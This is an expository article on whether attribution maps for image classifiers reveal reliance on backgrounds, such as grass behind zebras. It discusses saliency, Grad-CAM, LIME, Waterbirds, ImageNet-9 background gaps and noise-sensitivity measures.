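# Explanations of image classifiers when the background correlates with the label

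## Why it is hard to tell whether an explanation points to the animal or its surroundings

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra". Developers train it on labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Zebras live on grassland, so most photographs of zebras also show grassland. A classifier trained on them can learn to recognise zebras by the stripes, the grass or both, and its accuracy on similar photographs will not show which it uses.

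To find out, people compute explanations. For images the usual kind is an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a score for how much it contributed to the output. Software normally draws it as a heatmap over the photograph. Suppose the map for one zebra photograph glows over the grass. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier has learned the wrong thing, but that runs three questions together:

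1. Does the background go with the label in the data? "Background" here means everything outside the target object (the thing the label names), so it includes other animals and fence posts as well as grass. Counting photographs settles this one, and no classifier comes into it.

2. Does the classifier use the background? What matters is reliance: how much the output changes when somebody changes the grass and leaves the zebra alone.

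3. Does the explanation match that use? If it does, it is faithful, whether or not the use is sensible.

A background that correlates with the label may still have little influence on the classifier. Grass that often appears with zebras may appear just as often with gazelles and ostriches, in which case it does little to separate these classes, and training may give it little weight. It is also hard to tell whether an explanation faithfully reflects what the classifier uses, because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful.

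### What the classifier and the maps compute

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, each layer slides small filters over the grid below it. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarser grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network typical of its time, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its first answer was wrong on 39.7% of the validation images. Each training label was only a class name, with no information about which pixels belonged to the animal.

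The same paper introduced the gradient map, often called a saliency map. It measures how much the "zebra" score would change if a pixel's value changed very slightly. This is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value and kept the largest of the three colour channels. Because the map only measures the effect of very small changes, it can miss pixels that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire output. Similarly, stripes that are more than enough for "zebra" could get a low score on the map.

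Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer instead of on pixels. The version in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the derivative of the class score $y$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$, then averages the derivatives over each map to get its weight, $\alpha_k$. The heatmap is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative totals set to zero so that only evidence for the class remains. For networks of that time, the result was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. On an image 224 pixels wide, one cell covers 16 pixels each way, so a cell at the edge of a zebra covers both hide and grass.

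Integrated Gradients is the answer of Sundararajan and colleagues to the flat-slope problem. It needs a baseline, an image that stands for "nothing there", and for photographs they suggest plain black. The method fades the photograph in from the baseline in small steps, computes the derivatives at each step and accumulates them. For pixel $i$ of a photograph $x$ with baseline $x'$, the attribution is

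$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the classifier's output for the class. In practice 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral. The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. That is a useful bookkeeping guarantee, though it fixes only the total and not how much of it the zebra ought to get.

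LIME treats the classifier as a black box and needs no derivatives. As described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), it divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar adjoining pixels. It makes many copies of the photograph with random sets of patches greyed out and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are present, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and the user sees the few patches with the largest ones. The paper notes that the method fails on a classifier that labels any sepia photograph "retro", because no patch is responsible. Two runs can also disagree because the copies are random. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several known problems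 in a survey of the method and its many repairs.

### Two readings of the same map

If an explanation highlights the grass, the classifier may well be using the grass, because classifiers do rely on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) grouped the answers of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, by the background of the photograph. When the background contained railway tracks, CLIP answered "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the labelled object had nothing to do with trains.

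A map may also highlight a region that the network does not use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) demonstrates this with a network trained with the connections out of the lower part of its last feature maps permanently set to zero. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, therefore could not affect its answer. The network still had the right class among its top five 87.0% of the time, against 90.4% for the same network with those connections intact. The test images showed one animal in the upper part and a second animal of the same class in the unused strip. Grad-CAM still highlighted the strip, where the norm of the scores was about 22% of the norm for the whole map. This happens because Grad-CAM's averaging step gives each feature map a single weight, which is applied everywhere, including places that the later layers do not use. HiResCAM,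 a variant that keeps a separate weight for each cell, scored zero in the strip, but it also blanked a good deal of the image that the network could use.

The dead strip contained animals rather than grass, but the error does not depend on what the strip contains, so it could also highlight grass that the classifier ignores. In these maps, a viewer would have seen heat on an animal of the right species, and few people would think to question that. A map that highlights the zebra is as ambiguous as one that highlights the grass. Either the classifier uses the zebra, or its output depends on something else and the heat only happens to fall where people expect it.

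*Less is More* (2025) gives an example of the second possibility. One attribution method put its highest scores on a clownfish. When the researchers revealed the image piece by piece, starting with those regions, the model under test (LanguageBind) showed no positive response. It recognised the fish better from a selection that included some of the surrounding background. This is one image from a paper that proposes the competing method, so it shows only that this can happen.

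Sometimes neither reading fits. For a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) added a small white square to one corner of every car photograph in a cats-and-cars training set. The resulting classifier depended heavily on the square, with 98% accuracy on test images that had it and 63% on test images without it. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on that corner in all of the marked test images and in 92% of the unmarked ones, where the corner held nothing special. The maps correctly showed that the corner mattered to the classifier, but a person with only an unmarked photograph and its map could not have worked out why.

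Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of for their attribution method could separate faults in the classifier, faults in the method, and artifacts of altering the image. They argued from axioms instead. The alternative is to establish by separate means what the classifier relies on before looking at the attribution map.

### The husky and the wolf

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. This made snow a background cue, meaning a feature of the background that goes with the label in the data. They fitted a logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) to the output of an early layer of Inception, an existing Google network, instead of training a full network. Layers that early mostly capture local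 colour and texture, so the classifier probably had little chance of learning what a wolf looks like.

The researchers then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the photograph, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers therefore knew what the classifier was using before they showed anyone an explanation.

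The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

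| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large shift, even for a small group, but the case was easy. Snow is big, white and easy to name. It also matched the label perfectly, which rarely happens in real collections, where some zebras are photographed in zoos and many photos of grass contain no zebra. The experimenters knew the answer in advance, so the evaluators knew what to look for in the replies, whereas someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier doesn't know which cues to look for.

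The classifier's two errors also helped show that it relied on snow. Without them, snow and wolves would have coincided in all ten photographs, and its answers would have been consistent with a good wolf detector. Twelve students had named snow before they saw any explanation. The study had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the rise from 12 to 25 may come from the second look and the repeated question.

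The students never saw a good classifier, so a method that always highlighted the animal's surroundings would have scored equally well in this experiment, even though it would have turned people against a sound classifier just as effectively. The result is therefore decent evidence that people can act on a correct explanation, but weak evidence that LIME's explanations are correct. Even LIME's finding about the snow is open to some doubt. By default, LIME's software fills a removed patch with the patch's own mean colour, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe in *What does LIME really see in images?*. Sokol and Flach (2020) object in *LIMEtree* that snow filled in this way still looks like snow. Later user studies tested harder cues.

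### When using the background is reasonable

The students were right to lose trust in the wolf classifier, but this does not mean that a classifier should ignore backgrounds, because habitat is real evidence. A blurred striped animal is more likely to be a zebra on a savanna than in a pine forest, and a field biologist would reason that way too. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients assigned some of the credit to the leaf, and they saw no reason to count that as a mistake.

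Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how much image classifiers rely on the background. Across 35 models, including old convolutional networks and newer designs, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points when the object was cut out and placed on black, white or noise. Some of that loss may come from the strangeness of a cut-out rather than the missing habitat, though the three plain backgrounds gave similar results. They also erased the object and painted over the hole. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the true one, around nine times the chance rate.

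Backgrounds can also lower a classifier's accuracy when they suggest the wrong class. When Bersch and colleagues pasted objects into scenes from other classes, accuracy fell steadily as the scene's class became less similar to the object's. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower in the least similar scenes than in the most similar ones.

*The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025) found an even stronger signal in videos of wild apes, where the task is to name the animal's behaviour. Models trained on the background alone reached at least 65 to 70% of the performance of models trained on the animal alone. This result addresses the first of the three questions, because the figure measures how much the surroundings reveal about behaviour. It does not measure how much a model trained on whole videos relies on them.

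Whether such dependence is a fault is a judgement that people make on different grounds. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read a sample of papers on "spurious correlations", the field's name for patterns that a model ought not to use. In statistics the term means a correlation that is not causal, but very few of the papers used that definition. Most objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it would fail on new data, a human would not use it, or it could do harm. One of Bell and Wang's examples, a pneumonia classifier that had learned to detect a metal token X-ray technicians place in the corner of the image, fails on all four grounds. Grass behind a zebra is a less clear case. The grass is not part of the animal and the correlation will fail in zoo photos, but people use it too, and for most purposes it does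 no harm.

Whether a zebra classifier's reliance on grass is a problem usually depends on where it will be used. Grass is a helpful cue for sorting an archive of safari photographs much like those in the training set. If the same classifier is used with a fixed camera in a reserve, every frame shows grass, so the cue no longer distinguishes frames with zebras from empty ones and may cause false detections. If it is used to spot escaped zebras on roads, it would miss the animals it is meant to find. A faithful attribution map of a given safari photograph would be identical in all three cases, highlighting the grass to the extent that the classifier relies on it.

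## Choosing test images: how strongly the background goes with the label

Before computing an attribution map, it is worth counting how often zebras and grass appear together in a set of photographs. The count shows which images could distinguish a classifier that uses the zebra from one that uses the grass, and how many such images there are.

### Counting classes against backgrounds

The tool is a table with a row for each class and a column for each kind of background. Each cell holds the number of photographs, $n(y,b)$, with class $y$ and background $b$. Dividing a cell by its row total gives the probability of the background given the class:

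$$P(b \mid y) = \frac{n(y,b)}{\sum_{b'} n(y,b')}$$

One row on its own means little, because other grazers may stand on grass just as often as zebras do.

Waterbirds is a convenient dataset to work through, because its makers chose the proportions themselves. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, got the label "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each class went onto the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting counts:

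| | Land background | Water background | Total | Share on land | Share on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 | 5.0% | 95.0% |

The probability of a water background is 95.0% for a waterbird and 5.0% for a landbird, a gap of 90 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean that the background carries no information about the class.

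A classifier predicts the label from the picture, so dividing by the column totals is useful too. Of the 3,554 images with a land background, 98.4% show landbirds, but only 85.2% of the 1,241 images with a water background show waterbirds. Because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, the same 95% matching rule makes a land background much stronger evidence of a landbird than a water background is of a waterbird.

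The table also shows that a rule based on the background alone would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in the ordinary way and got an average test accuracy of 97.3%, only 2.3 points above that rule. The network's accuracy was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The average accuracy hides errors on waterbirds on land because the researchers weighted the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training set, even though their test set has half of each class on land and half on water. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only 1.2 percentage points.

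Two of their other classifiers, each trained for a single pass through the training images, show the same thing more clearly. Anyone choosing by average accuracy would have picked the one with ordinary training, which averaged 93.8% but got 6.7% on its worst group. The other used a method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the largest error, and it averaged 93.2% with 86.0% on its worst group.

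Exceptional images also need to come from outside the training set. The ordinary ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on its worst test group had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had probably memorised some of those 56, so classifying one correctly is poor evidence that it recognises waterbirds on land in general.

### When every photograph matches

Suppose somebody deletes the 240 mismatched images, leaving every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Accuracy is a weighted sum over the cells of the table,

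$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{y,b} P(y,b)\, a(y,b)$$

where $P(y,b)$ is the share of test images in a cell and $a(y,b)$ is the share of those that the classifier gets right. If the test images match perfectly too, the two mismatched cells have $P(y,b)=0$, and whatever the classifier would do there drops out of the sum. A perfect bird recogniser and a perfect scene recogniser both score 100%.

Even when a classifier makes mistakes, we cannot tell from its accuracy whether it recognises the bird or the background. An accuracy of 93% could come from a bird recogniser that fails on blurred birds or from a scene recogniser that fails on murky lakes. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would only make the accuracy estimate more precise. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would not help either, because it uses the same two combinations of label and background. Attribution maps might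 differ between the two classifiers, but we could not tell from these accuracy figures which map was faithful.

When the correlation is just below 100%, the problem is sample size, because few images are exceptions to the pattern. With 56 test images and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so a measured accuracy anywhere from 47% to 73% would be unsurprising. Reducing the margin to 10 points either way takes roughly 100 exceptions. An ordinary collection of 100 zebra photographs, 95 of them on grass, has only five, and each one changes the accuracy on that group by 20 points. This is why Sagawa and colleagues balanced their test set, which they could do only because they were making the images.

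### Four kinds of image set

| Kind | Examples | What its makers control | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Animals with Attributes 2, ImageNet | The class label | Backgrounds follow photographers' habits, and exceptions are scarce |
| Objects pasted onto new scenes | Waterbirds | How often each class gets each background | Edges, lighting, scale and plausibility |
| Real photographs sorted by context | NICO, MetaShift | How many photographs come from each context | Pose, distance and breed can change along with the context |
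| Edited or generated images | Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, Spawrious | The background, and sometimes the object's size and position | Repair marks, and whatever the image generator gets wrong |

Ordinary photographs are the right choice for estimating how well a classifier will do on similar photographs. They are weak evidence of why it does well, because nobody varied the background independently of the label.

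Pasting fixes that problem and supplies an exact object mask (the set of pixels that belong to the target object), because cutting out the bird requires one. However, the resulting images are artificial. A pasted bird may have a hard outline or be lit from the wrong side, and a seabird in a bamboo forest is unusual for reasons other than the missing water. Some background labels are also ambiguous, because the scenes contain both land and water. Researchers still use Waterbirds, for example in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), but it has only two classes and four types of scene. It is best treated as a controlled test case, since real collections are likely to be messier.

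NICO and MetaShift sort real, unedited photographs by context. NICO groups web photographs of each class by context, such as dogs on grass and dogs on snow. MetaShift builds similar groups from a collection in which people had already listed the objects in each photograph, so that cats with sofas can be compared with cats with sinks. CounterAnimal separates photographs of animals on common backgrounds from those on rare ones. The background is rarely the only difference between groups. Dogs on snow include more huskies, and a zebra in a zoo is usually nearer to the camera and may stand behind a fence. A drop in accuracy between two contexts therefore reflects these differences as well as the background.

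Generated images can combine any class with any background, in any quantity. Spawrious (2023) uses an image generator to place dog breeds in settings such as beaches and jungles. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) describes the correlations in Spawrious as many-to-many, meaning that a group of classes goes with a group of backgrounds, so no single background identifies a single class. This is closer to the case of zebras, which share their grass with other grazers. But the generator was trained on ordinary photographs, so it may draw a breed less well in settings where those photographs rarely showed that breed.

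None of the four is best for every purpose. Pasted images and sorted photographs make a good pair, because they have different faults. If a classifier fails on zebras pasted into car parks and also on real photographs of zebras in car parks, neither pasting marks nor a change of pose is likely to explain both failures.

### Animals with Attributes 2 describes species

Animals with Attributes 2 seems well suited to the zebra question because its 50 animal classes include zebras and its 85 attributes include both "stripes" and "plains". It has 37,322 photographs, an average of 746 per class, ranging from 100 of moles to 1,645 of horses. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced it to replace an older dataset whose photographs were not publicly available. The new photographs came from Flickr, Wikipedia and other public sources.

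However, the attributes are recorded by species, in a table with 50 rows and 85 columns, so every zebra photograph gets the values in the zebra row. A close-up of a zebra's head against a stable wall has the same value for "plains" as a photograph of a herd on the savanna. Likewise, the value for "stripes" is the same whether the zebra fills the frame or is so distant that its stripes blur into grey.

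The table is older than these photographs, so it could not have been based on them. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the dataset, traces the table to psychology and machine-learning papers of 1991 and 2006, and the photographs were collected in 2016. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) notes that the attributes describe behaviour and habitat as well as appearance. They suit the dataset's original purpose, which is to recognise a species from a description when there are no training photographs of it. Knowing that an animal lives on plains is useful for that purpose, even if a given photograph shows it in a pen.

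These attributes are useless for the class-by-background table, however. The yes-or-no version gives every photograph of a species the same value, so the share of zebra photographs marked "plains" must be 0% or 100%. A result of 100% would look like the hopeless case of perfect co-occurrence even if a third of the photographs were taken in zoos.

The dataset also has a version with graded values, which is easier to misread. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) rescales these values and interprets them as probabilities. For the other three datasets in that paper, the class values are averages over annotations of individual images, so a value of 0.8 means that the attribute is typically present in about 80% of a class's images. In Animals with Attributes 2, a value of 0.8 reflects how strongly people associate the attribute with the species,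 not how many photographs show it.

The same problem affects networks that learn the attributes. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) describes each image as annotated with 85 attributes, which is true of the data files but easy to misunderstand. The paper's models predict named concepts, then compute the class from them. In one version with nine concepts, a learned formula adds about 4.2 to the score for "deer" when "plains" is present. The network could have learned to predict "plains" from the deer's body, because the training labels for "plains" only separated some species from others, so the formula doesn't show that the classifier uses scenery. For the same reason, the network could have learned to predict "stripes" partly from grass.

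*VL-Taboo* (2022) had to estimate the attributes of individual photographs. It used models that compare images with text, and kept the species' attributes that best matched each photograph, about 20 on average. This is quick, but a model that has learned to associate zebras with plains may assign "plains" to a photograph of a zebra in a stable, which is the error the table is supposed to catch. For a single class, it is safer to have a person check the photographs. At ten seconds each, 500 photographs take less than an hour and a half.

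ISTA warns that the classes in Animals with Attributes 2 partly overlap with those in ImageNet, on which most of the networks discussed so far were trained. The curators of Animals with Attributes 2 made sure that its photographs did not repeat those of the older version, but anyone testing a classifier trained on ImageNet should also check for photographs that were in its training data.

### Small objects and objects near the edge

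A table of classes and backgrounds puts a zebra that fills the frame in the same cell as a zebra on the horizon. Fatima and colleagues tested how much the object's size matters with Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, a set of edited ImageNet photographs. They cut out the rectangle around each object and filled the hole with an image-repair program. Then they put the rectangle back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own repaired background or one from a randomly chosen image. Every picture was 224 pixels square.

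These accuracies are for ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five networks compared, with the object in the centre. Its accuracy on the unedited photographs was 85.86%.

| Side of the object's rectangle | Share of the picture | Own background | Random background | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 1/4 | 79.82% | 67.43% | 12.39 points |
| 84 pixels | 9/64 | 74.42% | 50.81% | 23.61 points |
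| 56 pixels | 1/16 | 59.62% | 20.15% | 39.47 points |

The same change of background lowers accuracy three times as much when the object is small. Position matters less than size. On a random background, moving the largest object from the centre to the corner lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, while shrinking it to the smallest size but keeping it in the centre lowered accuracy by 47 points.

Small objects have less detail, which explains part of the drop in accuracy, since accuracy fell by 20 points even on the object's own background. But the researchers also trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images from all twelve combinations of size, position and background. Its accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background was then 54.45%, versus 6.78% for the ResNet-50 in their main comparison. About half of these images evidently had enough detail for the network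 to classify the object. Some of the gain may come from getting used to pasted rectangles, which the original training never included.

Another weakness of the rectangles is that they include some of the original background, which may help the classifier. A box around a stick insect, for example, is mostly twigs. Fatima and colleagues also tried outlines from a segmentation program, and most accuracies were lower. They attribute this to poor outlines for small, thin objects, which is plausible, but losing the familiar background around the object could also have contributed. The repaired backgrounds are imperfect too, because any object that ImageNet's annotators had not boxed stayed in the scene.

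In a second version, the researchers deliberately chose backgrounds from classes such as "snorkel" and "volleyball", which ConvNeXt-Base could often identify even after the original object was removed. They pasted animals such as Chihuahuas and box turtles into these scenes. The model's accuracy was 45.4% for the largest animals in the centre and 1.0% for the smallest in the corner.

Fatima and colleagues found that objects in ImageNet cluster around the middle of the picture and that their bounding boxes fill about half of it on average. A tester who picks clear, well-framed zebras will therefore tend to pick the photographs in which the background matters least. Maps of those photographs are a poor guide to how the classifier handles a distant herd.

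### Fifteen classes with unusually strong cues

Size is part of the explanation, but across ImageNet's classes, Fatima and colleagues found only a weak relation between how small or off-centre the objects are and how often a network can name the class without them. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collects 15 classes with especially strong background cues. Six come from sport: skis, volleyballs, hockey pucks, baseball players, and the gymnast's balance beam and horizontal bar. Five are things people wear: sunglasses, miniskirts, snorkels, swimming caps and seat belts. The other four are patios, dog sleds, howler monkeys and the space bar of a keyboard.

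Most of these objects are small, thin or away from the centre, and they usually appear with something more conspicuous. A space bar comes with rows of keys, and a dog sled comes with dogs. Howler monkeys are an exception because they are fairly large and central in their photographs. However, they usually sit in dense foliage, and Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the leaves and branches are easy to recognise. The zebra could be similar, as a large animal on a distinctive background, although its stripes are distinctive too.

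For each ImageNet class, earlier work examined the five internal features that contributed most to one network's score, and people judged whether each feature belonged to the object. The set consists of 15 classes in which none of the five did. The selection is therefore based on what one classifier used, and nobody counted how often the cues occur with each label. The set is good for stress-testing an explanation method, but it cannot show how common such classes are, and another network might have produced a somewhat different list.

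Its most useful contribution here is its object masks, which cover 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. Five people outlined the object in each validation image, and a majority vote decided whether each pixel belonged to it. The masks revealed that standard preprocessing, which resizes a photograph and crops it to a central square before the classifier receives it, sometimes removes the object entirely. Any explanation for such an image can highlight only background, however good the explanation method is.

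### What to record before explaining anything

The first item to report is a table of image counts by class and background, covering the test images and, if available, the training images. Someone should assign the backgrounds by eye before seeing the classifier's predictions, with "mixed" as a separate category. For zebras, the columns might be grassland, bare earth, water, enclosure and mixed, and the rows should include the animals that the classifier is likely to confuse with zebras. The accuracy of the background-only rule should appear next to the table.

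Researchers should also record which photographs have object masks and where the masks came from. Hand-drawn outlines, rectangles and masks from segmentation programs differ most around legs, tails and tall grass, where attribution maps are hardest to judge. Each mask should be resized and cropped in the same way as its photograph. Researchers can then use it to measure and record the share of the final picture that the animal fills and the animal's distance from the centre.

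The last item is a list of photographs from outside the training set with unusual backgrounds, showing zebras on tarmac, in snow or indoors, and grassland with other animals or none. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the training images in each of their classes by the strength of the background cues. The bottom of such a ranking is a good place to look, but a new classifier would need a ranking of held-out images. If the search finds only five photographs, the record should give that number, since any accuracy computed from them will be very rough. If it finds none, testing the classifier's reliance on grass will require edited images.

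## Measuring how much a classifier uses the background

A table of how often each class appears with each background shows whether grass could help a classifier identify zebras, but measuring whether it does help requires changing the images. This measurement has to be made before anyone judges an attribution map. Comparing the map with one from another method isn't enough, because both methods could share a fault, and comparing it with the pixels a person thinks should matter isn't enough either, because the classifier may be using the wrong pixels.

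Changing only the background of an image, such as grass, is hard because cutting and pasting leaves marks, and the classifier may respond to these instead of the new scene.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) added a control for this problem in *Noise or Signal*. Their test set, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. Each class has 450 images, and each image comes in eight versions.

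| Version | Target object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle over it | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with copies of a strip of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
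| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class on the list |

The researchers filled holes with strips of background because they did not trust image-repair programs that learn from photographs. Such a program might learn that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect and paint one in, restoring the target object.

The background gap is the difference in accuracy between two of these versions:

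$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

In both versions, the same program cut out the object and pasted it onto another photograph, leaving rough edges and traces of the old background. A dog pasted onto the lawn from another dog's photograph still has a background typical of dogs, while a dog pasted onto a coral reef does not. Subtracting the classifier's accuracy on one version from its accuracy on the other should therefore cancel most of the effect of the editing.

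The control makes a large difference to the result, as the figures for two ResNet-50 models show. One was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad ones.

| Test images | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
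| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Accuracy on Mixed-Rand is 19.9 and 20.7 points lower than on the original photographs, which makes the two networks seem equally dependent on the background. When the drop is measured from the control instead, it is more than twice as large for the network trained on nine classes as for the 1,000-class network. The 1,000-class network had already lost about 14 of its 20 points on the control images, whose backgrounds still matched the class. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training images explained the difference between the two networks. Neither explained much of it, and they left the question open.

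The cancellation is probably not perfect, because a green fringe around a dog's fur is easier to see on a reef than on another lawn. Random backgrounds may therefore make the editing more obvious as well as making the image less typical. But the gap disappeared, as it should, when the researchers trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, where the background carries no information about the class. That network scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, while a network trained on the same number of original images scored 73.8% and 53.6%.

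For about 35% of the test photographs, the network trained on original images classified the photograph correctly but misclassified the same object on a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needed the background to classify these images. The 35% is likely an overestimate, because the network's accuracy also fell by 12 points when the new background came from the right class, so the editing must explain some of the failures. They also found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background in their collection would make a classifier name the background's class instead. That figure comes from searching for the worst background for each object, and random backgrounds cause far fewer errors.

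### Why better classifiers use backgrounds more and mind changes less

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tended to do better on images with the object removed, so they were better at using backgrounds. Yet these networks also tended to have smaller background gaps.

| Network trained on 1,000 classes | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on Only-BG-T | Background gap |
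|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate of five | 67.9% | 15.7% | 13.6 points |
| Most accurate of five | 80.0% | 20.6% | 7.8 points |

The trends are uneven, as one of the networks in between scored only 11.9% on the background alone, close to the 11.1% that guessing would give. For the five networks trained on nine classes, accuracy on backgrounds alone similarly rose from 41.5% to 45.7%, while the gap fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points.

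The two results are compatible because they describe different situations. When the object is removed, the background is the only evidence, so a network that recognizes backgrounds better is more accurate. A better network also recognizes objects better, so when the object is present, a clear view of a dog can outweigh a reef that would have determined a weaker network's answer. A high score on empty grassland therefore shows that a classifier can use grass, but not how much grass affects its answer when the image also contains a zebra.

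Newer networks are still good at classifying images from the background alone. In tests by Bersch and colleagues that erased the object from each image, the best model's top five guesses included the correct class about 40% of the time.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues added random noise to either the object or the background, rather than cutting and pasting, and compared the losses in accuracy. They used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with hand-drawn object masks. They tested roughly 5,000 of the test images at seven noise levels, ten times per level.

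Their measure is relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)}$$

Suppose accuracy is 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background. The average is 70%, and two accuracies with that average can differ by at most 60 points (40% and 100%). The actual gap is 20 points, so RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. If the average were 90%, the same 20-point gap would give an RFS of 1, because it would be the largest possible (80% and 100%). Dividing by the largest possible gap makes it fairer to compare a network that tolerates noise with one that doesn't. RFS is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does, and negative when the reverse is true.

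On average the networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background, but their training made a big difference. ResNets with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes, had the lowest RFS. This surprised the researchers, who had expected such networks to rely less on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues had also found that adversarial training did not shrink the background gap. Contrastive training, in which a network learns which pictures belong together or, as in CLIP, which captions belong to which pictures, lowered RFS too.

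Vision transformers, a newer design that divides the picture into patches and combines information across them, became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets stayed about the same. The results also varied by class. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more damage than noise on the object. Many of these trends did not show up in saliency maps alone, which is a practical reason to measure background use separately.

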